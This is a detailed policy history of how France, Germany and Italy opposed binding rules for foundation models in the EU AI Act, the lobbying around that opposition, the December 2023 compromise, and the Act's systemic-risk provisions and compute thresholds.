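1. The maker publishes a card with some information on bias. The governments listed bias studies only as an example of current practice, so the maker could argue that a short statement was enough.
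2. The recruitment firm notices the problem and reports it to the governance body. The governments mentioned companies as the ones who would report, and had nothing to say about job applicants or researchers.
3. The governance body announces a suspected violation.
4. The maker corrects its card, or leaves it as it is and pays no fine.
5. If the body sees the same failure repeatedly, officials analyse it, carry out an impact assessment, and may then propose sanctions. These would very likely need new legislation, which for the AI Act itself had already taken two and a half years.

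The recruitment firm keeps all its own duties as the provider of a high-risk system. The governments said the codes would ensure the necessary flow of information along the value chain, but the firm could not have enforced that flow.

The sanctions would also have applied only to breaches of transparency requirements, so the maker of a biased or dangerous model could have complied by describing it accurately. The governments wanted the codes to protect models against abuse, but they attached no penalty to this.

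Still, the scheme would have put some pressure on developers. A published model card gives researchers something to check, and public accusations can damage a company that sells to banks and governments. Model cards also required little extra work, since many developers already wrote them. The plan would have been a reasonable first step for developers who cared about their reputation among European customers, though it would have done less to influence others.

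### The reasons the governments gave

The three governments mainly argued that the risks came from how people used AI, not from the technology. The Commission's 2021 proposal followed this principle, which the governments called necessary for both innovation and safety. They did not answer the objection that some harms begin with the training data, however a customer uses the model.

Their objection to untested norms was stronger. Advocates and industry both accepted that nobody had a reliable way to evaluate general-purpose models. A law that required "appropriate" levels of safety and predictability would have left developers guessing, and the governments wanted legal certainty. They preferred to observe what developers did and legislate if that failed. But under their own plan, officials would have had little to observe, because no outsider would have tested the models.

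A German spokesperson in Brussels told TIME that Germany and France thought regulating foundation models "too much too early" would inhibit innovation, particularly for the companies leading their development. A French spokesperson said that France had always defended proportionate regulation that balanced innovation with fundamental rights.

Euronews reported a further argument that is not in the non-paper. If the strict rules applied only to the largest providers, mostly American, smaller European ones would seem to have an advantage, but customers might trust the smaller providers less. The three governments therefore wanted the same transparency rules for everybody. Reuters attributed the plan to bind only large providers to Parliament's June text, but Article 28b of that text covered every provider, so the governments were more likely answering the two-tier plan.

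This argument partly contradicts the others. If being subject to safety rules helps a company win customers, then binding rules can benefit companies as well as burden them, and a company could gain more trust by passing an outside test than by publishing its own model card. An opinion piece on Euronews (2023), published three days before the non-paper, similarly argued that unregulated models would cause harms that made the public distrust AI and hurt the European ecosystem that governments wanted to protect.

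### France: Mistral and the national champion

Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* called the governments' position a U-turn. There is some basis for this in France's case. While holding the Council presidency in May 2022, France drafted duties for the makers of general-purpose systems, even when they sold only a pre-trained model. By November 2023 it opposed binding rules for foundation models.

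France now had an AI company of its own to protect. Arthur Mensch and two other researchers founded Mistral AI in April 2023 to build large language models. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that the company had 22 employees, and that its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, little more than two months after it was founded. In June Macron announced €500 million for AI "champions". At the British AI Safety Summit in November, Le Maire named Mistral as a promising company, said that "before regulating, we must innovate", and called for the Act to regulate uses of AI rather than the models.

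Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also dined with Macron at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a sign that the dinner influenced the French position on the Act. Polu's remark is good evidence that start-ups could get the president's attention, but he did not identify the announcement in that remark, and it could equally have concerned funding.

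Cédric O was the most direct link between Mistral and the French government. He was Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022, then became an adviser to Mistral and one of its owners. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) calls him a cofounder of Mistral and the leader of its lobbying. In June 2023 he helped organise the letter from more than 150 executives opposing Parliament's text. In September he and Mensch joined a new government committee on generative AI, whose members also included Meta, Google, Renault and Dassault Systèmes. In October he warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral.

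O had taken a different view in office, telling a conference in New York in 2022 that "we need more regulation" and that he would accept a different framework from the American one to get it. He may have changed his mind because of his stake in Mistral or because ChatGPT had shown how far ahead American developers were. The two explanations are hard to separate, since Mistral was founded to close that gap.

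Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's transparency authority had forbidden O to lobby his former government colleagues or to own shares in technology companies, and that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. It does not explain how the ban on shares applied to Mistral, and it gives no record of a meeting between O and his former colleagues about the Act. It bases its case on his connections, his public campaigning and his seat on the committee. French senators criticised the conflict of interest, as did Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who told O on X that former officeholders should stay out of politics related to their old portfolio.

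Protecting a small company is also more consistent with France's 2022 draft than the word "U-turn" implies. That draft exempted small and medium-sized companies, so it would probably have exempted a start-up with 22 employees. Parliament's Article 28b had no such exemption. France had been willing to place duties on makers of general-purpose AI when they were large and foreign, which would be a rational position for a government with hopes for its own industry. But a wish to protect small companies does not explain why France also opposed tiers, which could have spared small developers the heaviest duties.

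French officials were also less worried about extreme risks than their American and British counterparts. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that France signed international declarations on the grave threats AI may pose while playing down those threats, and that it "almost sank" the Act. A government that doubted those risks would not be persuaded by the strongest argument for a stricter upper tier. France continued in this direction after the negotiations. GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* describes a February 2025 summit in Paris where Macron announced $113 billion of AI investment and called for simpler rules. This suggests that France had a general policy of promoting French AI, with Mistral as the leading example but probably not the only reason for it.

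### Germany: Aleph Alpha and a divided coalition

Aleph Alpha, a language model developer, had similar access in Berlin. Corporate Europe Observatory counts 12 meetings between the company and ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023, including meetings with Scholz, Habeck and Volker Wissing, the minister for digital affairs. In August, Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, was a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg, where he met the entire government. In lobbying papers that the German watchdog LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate only the application of models.

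Andrulis said the same in public. "Use cases yes, but foundational technology not at all," he told a panel in October. Habeck, who was also on the panel, worried that very large companies could comply with the Act while smaller ones struggled, and he cited Aleph Alpha. Habeck later attended the press conference where the company announced that it had raised $500 million, and said, "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much."

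The German state had several interests in Aleph Alpha. Baden-Württemberg was already using the company's software in its civil service, and Wissing hoped to bring it to the federal administration as soon as possible. Aleph Alpha's investors included SAP and Bosch, two of Germany's largest companies. The government had announced in August that it would nearly double public funding for AI research, to almost €1 billion over two years. An internal economy ministry memo from April 2023 recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much media coverage. Ministers therefore had a political reason to be seen with a successful start-up, apart from any argument about the law.

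Scholz governed with a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and the liberal Free Democrats. Habeck's economy ministry, run by the Greens, and Wissing's digital ministry, run by the Free Democrats, were jointly in charge of the AI Act. Commenting on the non-paper, Wissing said that Germany had to regulate applications and not technology "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide", while Habeck's state secretary, Franziska Brantner, spoke of balancing opportunities and risks in a technical and legal field that nobody had yet defined.

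Franziska Brantner's *Berlin, Paris und Rom einig über KI-Regulierung in der EU*, published on her website, indicates that the agreement also settled differences within Germany's government, calling it important for the EU and an important step for the coalition. The need for a coalition compromise could explain the odd combination of "mandatory" and "self-regulation". Wissing got a text that left regulation of the technology to its developers, while the Greens got a compulsory model card and the possibility of sanctions. No document confirms that the parties traded these points, and the gap between them was narrow by then, since the economy ministry had itself said that laws should apply to the use of AI.

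Germany's doubts also predated Aleph Alpha's 2023 meetings. It had already asked for changes when it accepted the Council's general approach in December 2022. German politicians outside the government were also divided. Voss, a Christian Democrat, said that Parliament could not accept the proposal because even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament had already asked for.

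### Italy: industrial policy and little else on record

Italy's reasons are much less well documented. Its representation in Brussels did not reply to TIME before publication, and no Italian company featured in press coverage of the dispute as Mistral and Aleph Alpha did. The best evidence is Urso's statement in Rome that AI policy was a priority the three countries needed to work on at EU level "hand-in-hand with industry". He was also preparing national legislation, and he promised to take the subject to the G7, which Italy would chair in 2024.

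Decode39's *Italy strengthens AI efforts with France and Germany* summarises the ministers' approach as streamlined rules, support for start-ups and small firms, and investment. The press release adds that the three countries welcomed a European consortium that would share computing power and data to develop foundation models. Italy could expect to benefit from such projects without having a leading developer of its own. It also gained a place beside France and Germany in a group that dealt with other industrial issues, including raw materials.

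The non-paper's reference to the G7 principles would have fitted Urso's plans for the Italian presidency, but it is a guess that this motivated Italy. Any explanation of Italy's position is less certain than the explanations for France and Germany.

### The industry federations

Older and larger industries agreed with the start-ups. On 17 November, the day before the non-paper, Table.Media reported that the Federation of German Industries (BDI) and MEDEF, the largest French employers' federation, had written to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier approach. The letter can't have caused the governments' position, because they had been working together since October and had blocked the talks a week earlier. But it showed ministers that their position had support well beyond the two start-ups.

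Industry groups issued more statements after the non-paper. On 23 November DIGITALEUROPE and national digital associations named foundation models as one of two remaining sticking points, and pointed out that barely 3% of the world's AI unicorns (private companies worth more than $1 billion) came from the EU. DIGITALEUROPE's members include Airbus and SAP, but also Apple and Google. The next day the European Round Table for Industry, a group of heads of large European companies, wrote to Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová. Its *ERT Letter on Regulation of Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2023) argued that stricter duties for these models would regulate the technology rather than the actual risk of an application.

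Six trade associations signed DOT Europe's statement of 27 November, *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023): BSA, CCIA, the Developers Alliance, DOT Europe, eco and ITI. Several of them represent the largest American technology companies. They made the governments' argument that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and they also objected to new requirements on copyrighted training data. They wrote that EU copyright law already allowed text and data mining and let rightsholders opt out, and that nobody had assessed the impact of adding more rules so late.

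The associations wanted more legislation than the governments on one point, asking for information-sharing rules in the Act itself, while the non-paper left these to the codes of conduct. Nothing suggests that the governments copied their text from the associations, whose statement came nine days after the non-paper.

### Did start-ups or American companies move the governments?

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" after American companies had failed to. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University covering June 2022 to December 2023, reaches a similar conclusion. Wang observes that EU legislators resisted heavy lobbying from multinational companies until June 2023 but made large concessions after local firms became involved. He attributes this to the start-ups'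 better access to their own governments, the greater credibility of their information, and values closer to those of European officials, such as technological sovereignty.

The comparison is flawed because both the lobbyists and the institutions they lobbied were different. Parliament kept its position in June, while the resistance in November came from national governments, which had different interests and were also hearing from industrial federations. Parliament might have resisted Mistral too, and the three governments might have opposed the rules even without its lobbying.

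Even so, there is good direct evidence of the start-ups' influence. Ministers named Mistral and Aleph Alpha when explaining their worries about the law, and in the November talks France and Germany argued that home-grown companies such as Mistral would suffer. The companies met the governments in the months before the governments hardened their position. That position resembled what the companies had asked for, although Aleph Alpha's Jonas Andrulis had wanted no regulation of foundational technology at all and the governments asked for compulsory model cards.

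The two-tier plan creates a problem for this explanation. An upper tier for the most capable models would have fallen mainly on American developers. A government that only wanted to help Mistral might have welcomed it. There are a few possible answers:

- The negotiators had not settled the boundary, and some of the compute thresholds under discussion were low enough to catch small developers.
- The lower tier would still have placed binding duties on every foundation model.
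- Mistral hoped to build models that could compete with the best, so it might have reached the upper tier later.

The last answer fits Mensch's argument. He told TIME that regulating applications was the only enforceable approach and, in Europe, "the only way to prevent US regulatory capture". He seems to have feared that large American companies could comply with, and even help write, rules that would keep challengers out.

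The other explanation is that American companies worked through the start-ups. The American companies had a motive because they made most of the models that the upper tier would have covered, and they had turned to national governments after Parliament adopted its rules. Meta and Google also sat on the French committee with O and Mensch. According to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, many people involved in the Act noticed that lobbying by Microsoft, Google and others had declined late in the negotiations.

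A drop in lobbying would be consistent with the large companies having handed the work to Mistral, but also with their seeing that Mistral was doing it anyway and that they had no reason to spend money on it. They had not stopped entirely, as the associations' statement of 27 November shows. Microsoft's published position also differed from Mistral's. In September Microsoft had been willing to keep a narrower category of foundation models in the law, whereas Mensch wanted no rules for models. A company using Mistral to speak for it would presumably have wanted the two messages to match, unless it was trying to make its own request seem moderate.

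The evidence therefore better supports a modest version of the start-up explanation. Mistral and Aleph Alpha gave the French and German governments a concrete reason to act on preferences they largely already had. American companies plausibly benefited without directing the opposition. The explanation does not account well for Italy's position.

### Mistral's deal with Microsoft

In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. Corporate Europe Observatory compared this to Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI, though on a much smaller scale.

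The announcement embarrassed the politicians who had defended Mistral as a route to European independence. Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already being prepared while negotiators were discussing the Act. Green MEPs asked Commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front for its lobbying, which would have breached the transparency rules. The Commission separately said it would look at the partnership under competition law.

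Microsoft's deal with Mistral shows that the two companies had a common commercial interest by February, and it weakens the claim that exempting Mistral from rules would keep Europe independent of American suppliers. It does not prove that they coordinated in November. A start-up that trains large models needs a lot of computing power, and Microsoft is one of the few companies that sell it, so they had good reason to do business whatever the law said. The €15 million involved is also small compared with the $500 million that Aleph Alpha raised.

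Evidence of when Mistral and Microsoft began negotiating, and whether they discussed the Act, would settle much of the question. If the talks started before December 2023, Mistral failed to tell its political supporters something they would have wanted to know. Only messages about the Act could show that Mistral was lobbying on Microsoft's behalf, and Corporate Europe Observatory does not provide any.

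## The advocates' response and the December 2023 deal

The three governments circulated their non-paper on 18 November 2023, and negotiators planned to finish the Act on 6 December. That left advocates of binding rules for foundation models 18 days to change minds. Parliament already agreed with them, so most wrote to national leaders, especially those in Berlin.

### Letters to Berlin, Paris and Rome

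On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that a weakened or failed Act would be a "historic failure" if it left out foundation models. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) quotes the letter but does not name any of the signatories. Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, also campaigned. In *Help against watering down the AI act!*, a message to a mailing list of internet researchers, he asked readers to sign a petition on the same website that his article links to for the letter.

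The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published "Protect the EU AI Act" the same month. FLI argued that companies could pick the parts of a code that suited them, and that nobody would have a clear way to detect and remedy breaches. It also doubted that the risk of a bad reputation would discipline developers, because a few companies supplied most of the models and their customers had no alternative. Google researchers had introduced model cards in 2019 and many developers already used them, so FLI expected that making them compulsory would change little. It preferred the documentation requirements in Parliament's text, which covered data sources, foreseeable risks, mitigation measures and benchmark results.

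FLI wrote that the three governments wanted to exempt foundation models from regulation entirely. This was an overstatement, because the governments had proposed a compulsory model card. The point about market concentration is stronger, because their plan relied on public criticism unless and until sanctions were introduced.

Two days before the experts' letter, the AI4People Institute, a Brussels organisation that works on AI ethics, wrote to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz, with copies to the heads of the Commission and Parliament, the Spanish prime minister, Commissioner Thierry Breton and both rapporteurs. The philosopher Luciano Floridi of Yale and the institute's president, Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, signed the letter, *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), and 16 others co-signed. The co-signatories included Virginia Dignum, one of ALLAI's founders, and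 Patrice Chazerand, a former public affairs director at DIGITALEUROPE, which was lobbying for the other side.

The signatories made three arguments against codes of conduct:

- A company that spends nothing on its code gains an advantage over one that takes its code seriously.
- Developers would not know whether they might face fines later, since legislators might have to add direct rules after passing the Act.
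- If each company or sector wrote its own rules, regulators and companies would have to deal with a patchwork of standards.

The first argument is the best of the three because it gives careful developers a reason to want binding rules. The third is weaker because the governments had suggested that the codes could follow common G7 principles. The signatories also asked for approval of the Act "in its original form", by which they presumably meant the compromise they requested at the end, one that kept the Act's ambition. Read literally, the phrase refers to the Commission's 2021 text, which had no rules for foundation models.

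In a covering statement, *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), AI4People accused the three governments of representing non-European interests and credited Breton with saying so first. The accusation fits poorly with ministers' public statements, which were mostly about Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

Authors and translators had reacted even sooner. On 21 November Netzwerk Autorenrechte, a network of 15 associations with 16,500 members in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, sent its *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung* to Scholz and his ministers Robert Habeck and Volker Wissing. The network asked the government to drop its new position, arguing that this protected companies that had used books and personal data without permission, at the expense of the people whose work had made the models possible. Three days later it addressed a wider version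 to Macron and Meloni as well and opened it as a petition. With three days left to run, the petition had 4,265 supporters, including 3,640 in Germany, where it needed 50,000.

Criticism also came from institutions with more standing. In a statement on 29 November, covered by ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023), Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, told the three governments not to bow to the tech industry and called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one. Table.Media reported the next day that the German data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation. Their opposition was awkward for Berlin because they were public officials who would be dealing with many of the same companies.

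On 29 November, the campaign group Control AI published a YouGov poll. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) reports that more than two-thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models. More than 80% of the 1,000 people questioned in France, Germany, Italy and Spain wanted the companies that make AI models to be legally liable for damage. The poll was useful evidence against a claim that only specialists cared, but it gave negotiators little help with the details. Few respondents could have had a view on tiers or documentation, and liability for damage is different from safety duties before release.

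### Small firms and rights groups had other priorities

FLI, AI4People and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, all cited the European DIGITAL SME Alliance as an ally. The Centre did so in a defence of Article 28b, which it described as placing more scrutiny on larger models. Parliament's article in fact treated all foundation models alike, though the compromise then under discussion did not.

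The European DIGITAL SME Alliance objected to pure self-regulation, the German public broadcaster DW reported. But its position ahead of the December talks, set out in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, was halfway between the two camps. It welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized companies that developed models, and wanted rules only for large, dominant providers, who would have to pass an assessment by an outside body.

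The Alliance suggested identifying these providers by a combination of computing power, number of end users and number of business users, as in the EU's Digital Markets Act. This would have covered the suppliers its members depended on, but it would have exempted a start-up with a very capable model and few customers, the case that worried safety groups.

Rights organisations agreed that model makers needed rules, but spent much of their effort on other issues. More than 60 groups, including Amnesty International, Access Now and EDRi, signed a letter coordinated by Liberties, a network of civil liberties organisations, and two partners. Its central demand was that anyone using a high-risk system be required to assess its effects on fundamental rights first. In the hiring example, this duty would fall on the employer. The groups were also fighting over facial recognition, which took attention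 away from foundation models.

### What each side could refuse

Parliament's main leverage was that the Act could not pass without its approval. Its negotiators had ended the November meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Axel Voss had said that Parliament could not accept the non-paper. Parliament had already accepted different rules for different models and could no longer hope to get Article 28b in full, but it could still threaten to reject an Act that relied only on codes of conduct for foundation models.

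The three governments needed only one more country to block the law in the Council, so they could threaten to withhold their votes. Industry supported their position. On 23 November, DIGITALEUROPE and other associations wrote that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable" or "high-impact". If accepted, that argument would have ruled out an upper tier, however it was defined.

The Spanish presidency had to find a text that both sides could accept, and it was flexible from early on. IAPP reported on 20 November that Carme Artigas, Spain's state secretary for AI, had said negotiators should be open to changing the model rules if the rules preserved transparency. The presidency asked the governments' ambassadors for a revised mandate in two parts, with the general provisions on Wednesday 29 November and foundation models on Friday 1 December. By 30 November the German AI Association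 (2023), whose members included developers who had opposed Parliament's text, had welcomed the efforts to reconcile the two positions and pointed to the Commission's compromise as the latest attempt.

Voters would elect a new Parliament in June 2024, and officials still needed weeks to turn a political deal into legal text before the old one could vote. If the talks failed in December, they would pass to a new Council presidency with little time left, and perhaps to a Parliament with different priorities. Delay was worst for those who most wanted the Act, including most of Parliament and the Spanish presidency. It mattered less to a government that disliked the model rules, but a government that let the talks fail would also lose the bans and the rules on high-risk uses, and would have to explain this at home. The German experts appealed to the fear of that outcome when they warned of a historic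 failure.

On 6 December, the day the trilogue opened, The Future Society tried to weaken the argument about cost by publishing an analysis of what Parliament's rules would cost developers. At a Science Media Center Germany briefing the next day, Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt an der Oder, estimated that developing a model with 10^24 FLOP would cost about €60 million and that compliance would cost about 1% of that, or some €600,000. The Future Society had an interest in a low figure because it was campaigning for tiers. The percentage would be higher for a cheaper model, because documentation and testing costs do not shrink in proportion to the training budget. Still, €600,000 was manageable for a company that could raise hundreds of millions, as Aleph Alpha had.

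### The session of 6 to 8 December

The negotiators had to settle the rules for foundation models and police surveillance in the same session. Parliament had voted in June for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, but governments wanted the police to be able to use it in serious cases. Since nothing was final until the negotiators had agreed on the whole Act, either side could in principle concede on one subject in return for a gain on the other.

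The negotiators began on Wednesday 6 December and talked through the night. The Science Media Center had scheduled its briefing on the results for Thursday, but the official press conference had been postponed several times and the negotiators were still arguing about facial recognition. Journalists were already reporting an agreement on foundation models. Hacker thought the agreement probably followed the Spanish text of 28 November and that France, Germany and Italy had failed to impose self-regulation. He did not yet know whether the negotiators had settled the treatment of open-source models. The negotiators paused on Thursday, resumed on Friday, and reached a deal late that night.

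The sequence suggests that negotiators did not wait for a trade over surveillance before agreeing on the model rules. MEPs may still have been more willing to give way on policing once they had binding rules for models, but no published record of the session shows whether they were.

On general-purpose AI, Parliament made these concessions:

- **Duties for ordinary models.** Parliament had wanted every developer to reduce risks, check training data for bias and secure its model. Under the deal, developers below the upper tier only had to document their models, inform the companies that built on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.
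- **Open source.** Parliament had given open foundation models no exemption. The deal freed them from the documentation duties unless they posed systemic risk.
- **The AI Office.** Parliament had envisaged a strong, independent body. It became part of the Commission, a change that Friedl and Gil Gasiola (2024), in *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, feared would leave it short of money.

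The three governments gave up the core of their non-paper. The duties on models were binding from the start, and the law had two tiers, although the governments had opposed any tiered approach. They kept a prominent role for codes, which developers could use to show they met their legal duties. The lower tier was also close to the transparency they had been willing to accept, although they had wanted sanctions to come later, if at all.

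The threshold for the upper tier fell from Spain's 10^26 FLOP to 10^25. Two days after the talks ended, Hacker's *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) placed GPT-4, possibly Gemini, and perhaps one or two others above the threshold. The number suited both camps fairly well because it covered the leading American model but nothing that Mistral or Aleph Alpha had released.

Safety and rights groups also regained some of what they had lost in the Spanish text. The deal added adversarial testing, or red-teaming, for the most capable models, and the final text added fundamental rights to the definition of systemic risk. In exchange, the Spanish requirement to evaluate every general-purpose model with standardised methods was limited to the upper tier.

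### An unfinished text and a new Mistral model

The institutions announced the deal before there was a final text, and people drew opposite conclusions about how it treated open-source models. A Commission official wrote that there were no exemptions, apparently meaning none from the rules on systemic risk. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, celebrated a newspaper report of broad exemptions. Hacker read the deal as exempting ordinary open models from all the minimum standards. The final text exempted these models from some of the standards but still required a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content.

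Hacker (2023) noted in *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* that Mistral released its new Mixtral model as open source two days after the deal. Mixtral was much smaller than the models it competed with. Under the new rules, a developer in Mistral's position could release such a model with very few obligations.

### The votes of February and March 2024

On 11 December Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it would no longer produce or invent, and French officials kept seeking changes while the technical teams wrote the text. Germany also hesitated, and Wissing's digital ministry, which had argued against regulating the technology, took until the end of January to agree.

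Creative workers again focused on the German government. In late January the associations of Germany's cultural, creative and media industries sent it an open letter about the Act, coordinated by the authors' rights group Initiative Urheberrecht. The letter included a note with the economy ministry's estimate that the sector produced €106.4 billion in value added, second only to vehicle manufacturing, and had more than 1.2 million core workers. Habeck and Wissing had defended the non-paper on economic grounds, and the figures were a reminder that other businesses besides a few AI start-ups had something at stake.

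Germany's decision settled the outcome in the Council. France and Italy together have about 28% of the EU's population, and without Germany they would have needed at least two more governments to block the law. They would also have been opposing a deal that the Council's presidency had negotiated. On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors approved the text unanimously. Friedl and Gil Gasiola, two legal researchers, wrote a few days later that the vote had ended fears that the three governments could still stop the law.

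France's vote in favour doesn't mean it had changed its mind. A government that expects to lose has little reason to vote against a law it will have to apply, and the details of the codes, thresholds and standards were still open. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March by more than ten to one.

### Who was satisfied

For models above the threshold, the deal delivered much of what people worried mainly about catastrophic risks had hoped for. They wanted binding rules on every sufficiently capable model, no exemption from safety rules for open models, and an AI Office that could demand tests for dangerous abilities. Some were also encouraged that the EU had adopted binding rules after industry and several governments had mobilised against them. The obvious gap was outside certification before release, which FLI had wanted since 2022.

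Hacker supported the deal but thought the lower tier "extremely toothless". He argued that models trained with 10^24 FLOP, such as GPT-3.5, already posed safety and security risks, and asked the Commission to lower the threshold to that level. He also wanted outside testers and access for vetted researchers, as the Digital Services Act provides for large platforms. He favored prohibiting the open release of models trained with around 10^23 FLOP, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. That would have covered models on the scale of GPT-3, which was then three years old, and would have harmed open-source developers more than anything Parliament had proposed.

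At the December briefing, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute had compared red-teaming to investigating a house by questioning the doorman. Testers can learn something from how a model responds to a request for bomb-making instructions, but they can't inspect the model itself. She wanted audits with deeper access in addition to red-teaming. Her criticism applies to the deal's upper tier, which required adversarial testing but did not oblige developers to open their models to independent researchers.

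The result was worse from a rights perspective. Friedl and Gil Gasiola pointed out that providers of ordinary models had no duty to reduce the risks they documented, including discrimination and privacy breaches. They thought the compute threshold measured a technical property when social impact mattered more. They also criticised the exemption for open models. In their view, big companies were already labelling models open source mostly to exploit the work of unpaid developers, knowing that hardly anyone else could use or reproduce the models.

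The coalition wanted everyone who used high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's rights. The final text required this only of public bodies, private companies providing public services, and users of AI for credit scoring and certain insurance decisions. It left out most private employers, including those that used AI for hiring. People could complain to the authorities about breaches of the Act, but the final text dropped the authorities' duty to respond.

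The day before Parliament's vote in March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), the German group LobbyControl and the French Observatoire des Multinationales gave the harshest verdict. They said that lobbying had largely exempted general-purpose AI from the rules and had removed checks on fundamental rights, and they blamed the German and French governments. Compared with Article 28b, this fairly describes the lower tier, but it leaves out the upper tier, where providers had to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

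The watchdogs also warned that companies that had enjoyed privileged access during the negotiations could use it again in the next stage. Officials still had to write many implementing acts, standards and thresholds, and it was unclear who would sit on the body advising the new AI Office.

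## What the systemic-risk provisions require

The rules for general-purpose AI models are in Chapter V of the AI Act, Articles 51 to 56, with definitions in Article 3 and fines in Article 101.

### The definitions in Article 3

Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model by its generality and the range of tasks it can perform competently, but includes no test a company can use to check whether its own model qualifies. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

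Training a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation. Its earlier examples included models that universities and research nonprofits had built with less computation, and officials did not think the Act should cover such models.

The test is only indicative. The rules also cover unusually versatile models trained with less compute than the threshold, and they exclude a model that can only transcribe speech, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

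For the upper tier, Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale along the value chain, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces this definition beside the duties that depend on it.

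This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of systemic risk. If thousands of firms used a small translation model that always translated "doctor" as male, the fault would be widespread and affect fundamental rights. But it would probably not be a systemic risk in law, because it doesn't come from frontier capabilities. The common-fault argument, which many advocates had used, therefore had little influence on the definition.

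### How a model enters the upper tier

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two routes, through the model's capabilities or through a decision by the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* adds the procedure. Together they work like this:

1. **Capabilities.** A model belongs in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools, indicators and benchmarks.
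2. **Presumption.** If the model's training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, the law presumes that it has them.
3. **Notification.** The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it.
4. **Rebuttal.** With its notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the tier.
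5. **Designation.** The Commission can also place a model in the tier itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It can do the same to a provider that failed to notify.
6. **Review.** A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The Commission also has to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date.

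The notification deadline can fall before training starts. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission reasons that a large training run takes considerable planning, so a developer can forecast its computation. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed tying the deadline to the moment when a developer commits resources to the main training run. They also wanted the rules to explain how certain a developer has to be before it must notify. Otherwise, a company could wait until the run was nearly over and say that it had not been sure.

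The right to rebut is narrower than it looks, because Article 52 limits it to exceptional cases based on a model's specific characteristics. A provider might argue that its model, though above the threshold, is well behind the best ones and so lacks high-impact capabilities as Article 3(64) defines them. That seems a fair reading of the definition, but being two years behind the frontier is not very exceptional.

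When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission must consider the criteria in *Annex XIII*, reproduced by Springlex (2024). These include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data set, the training computation, the types of input and output, benchmark results, and the numbers of business users and registered end-users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. In the Spanish presidency's text, reaching that number put a model directly in the upper tier, but under the enacted law it is only one factor in the Commission's decision.

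The annex is therefore the main way the provisions could address widespread faults. But a designation must still rest on capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the frontier models, and nobody can force the Commission to start the process. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note that MLex had seen, reports that further work on the systemic-risk criteria was among the tasks the Commission had set aside for the year.

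### Calculating a model's training compute

The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate training computation, from the hardware and from the model's architecture. The hardware method adds a fourth factor, utilisation, to the simple multiplication of chips, speed and time:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it achieves in practice. In large training runs it is often about a third, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

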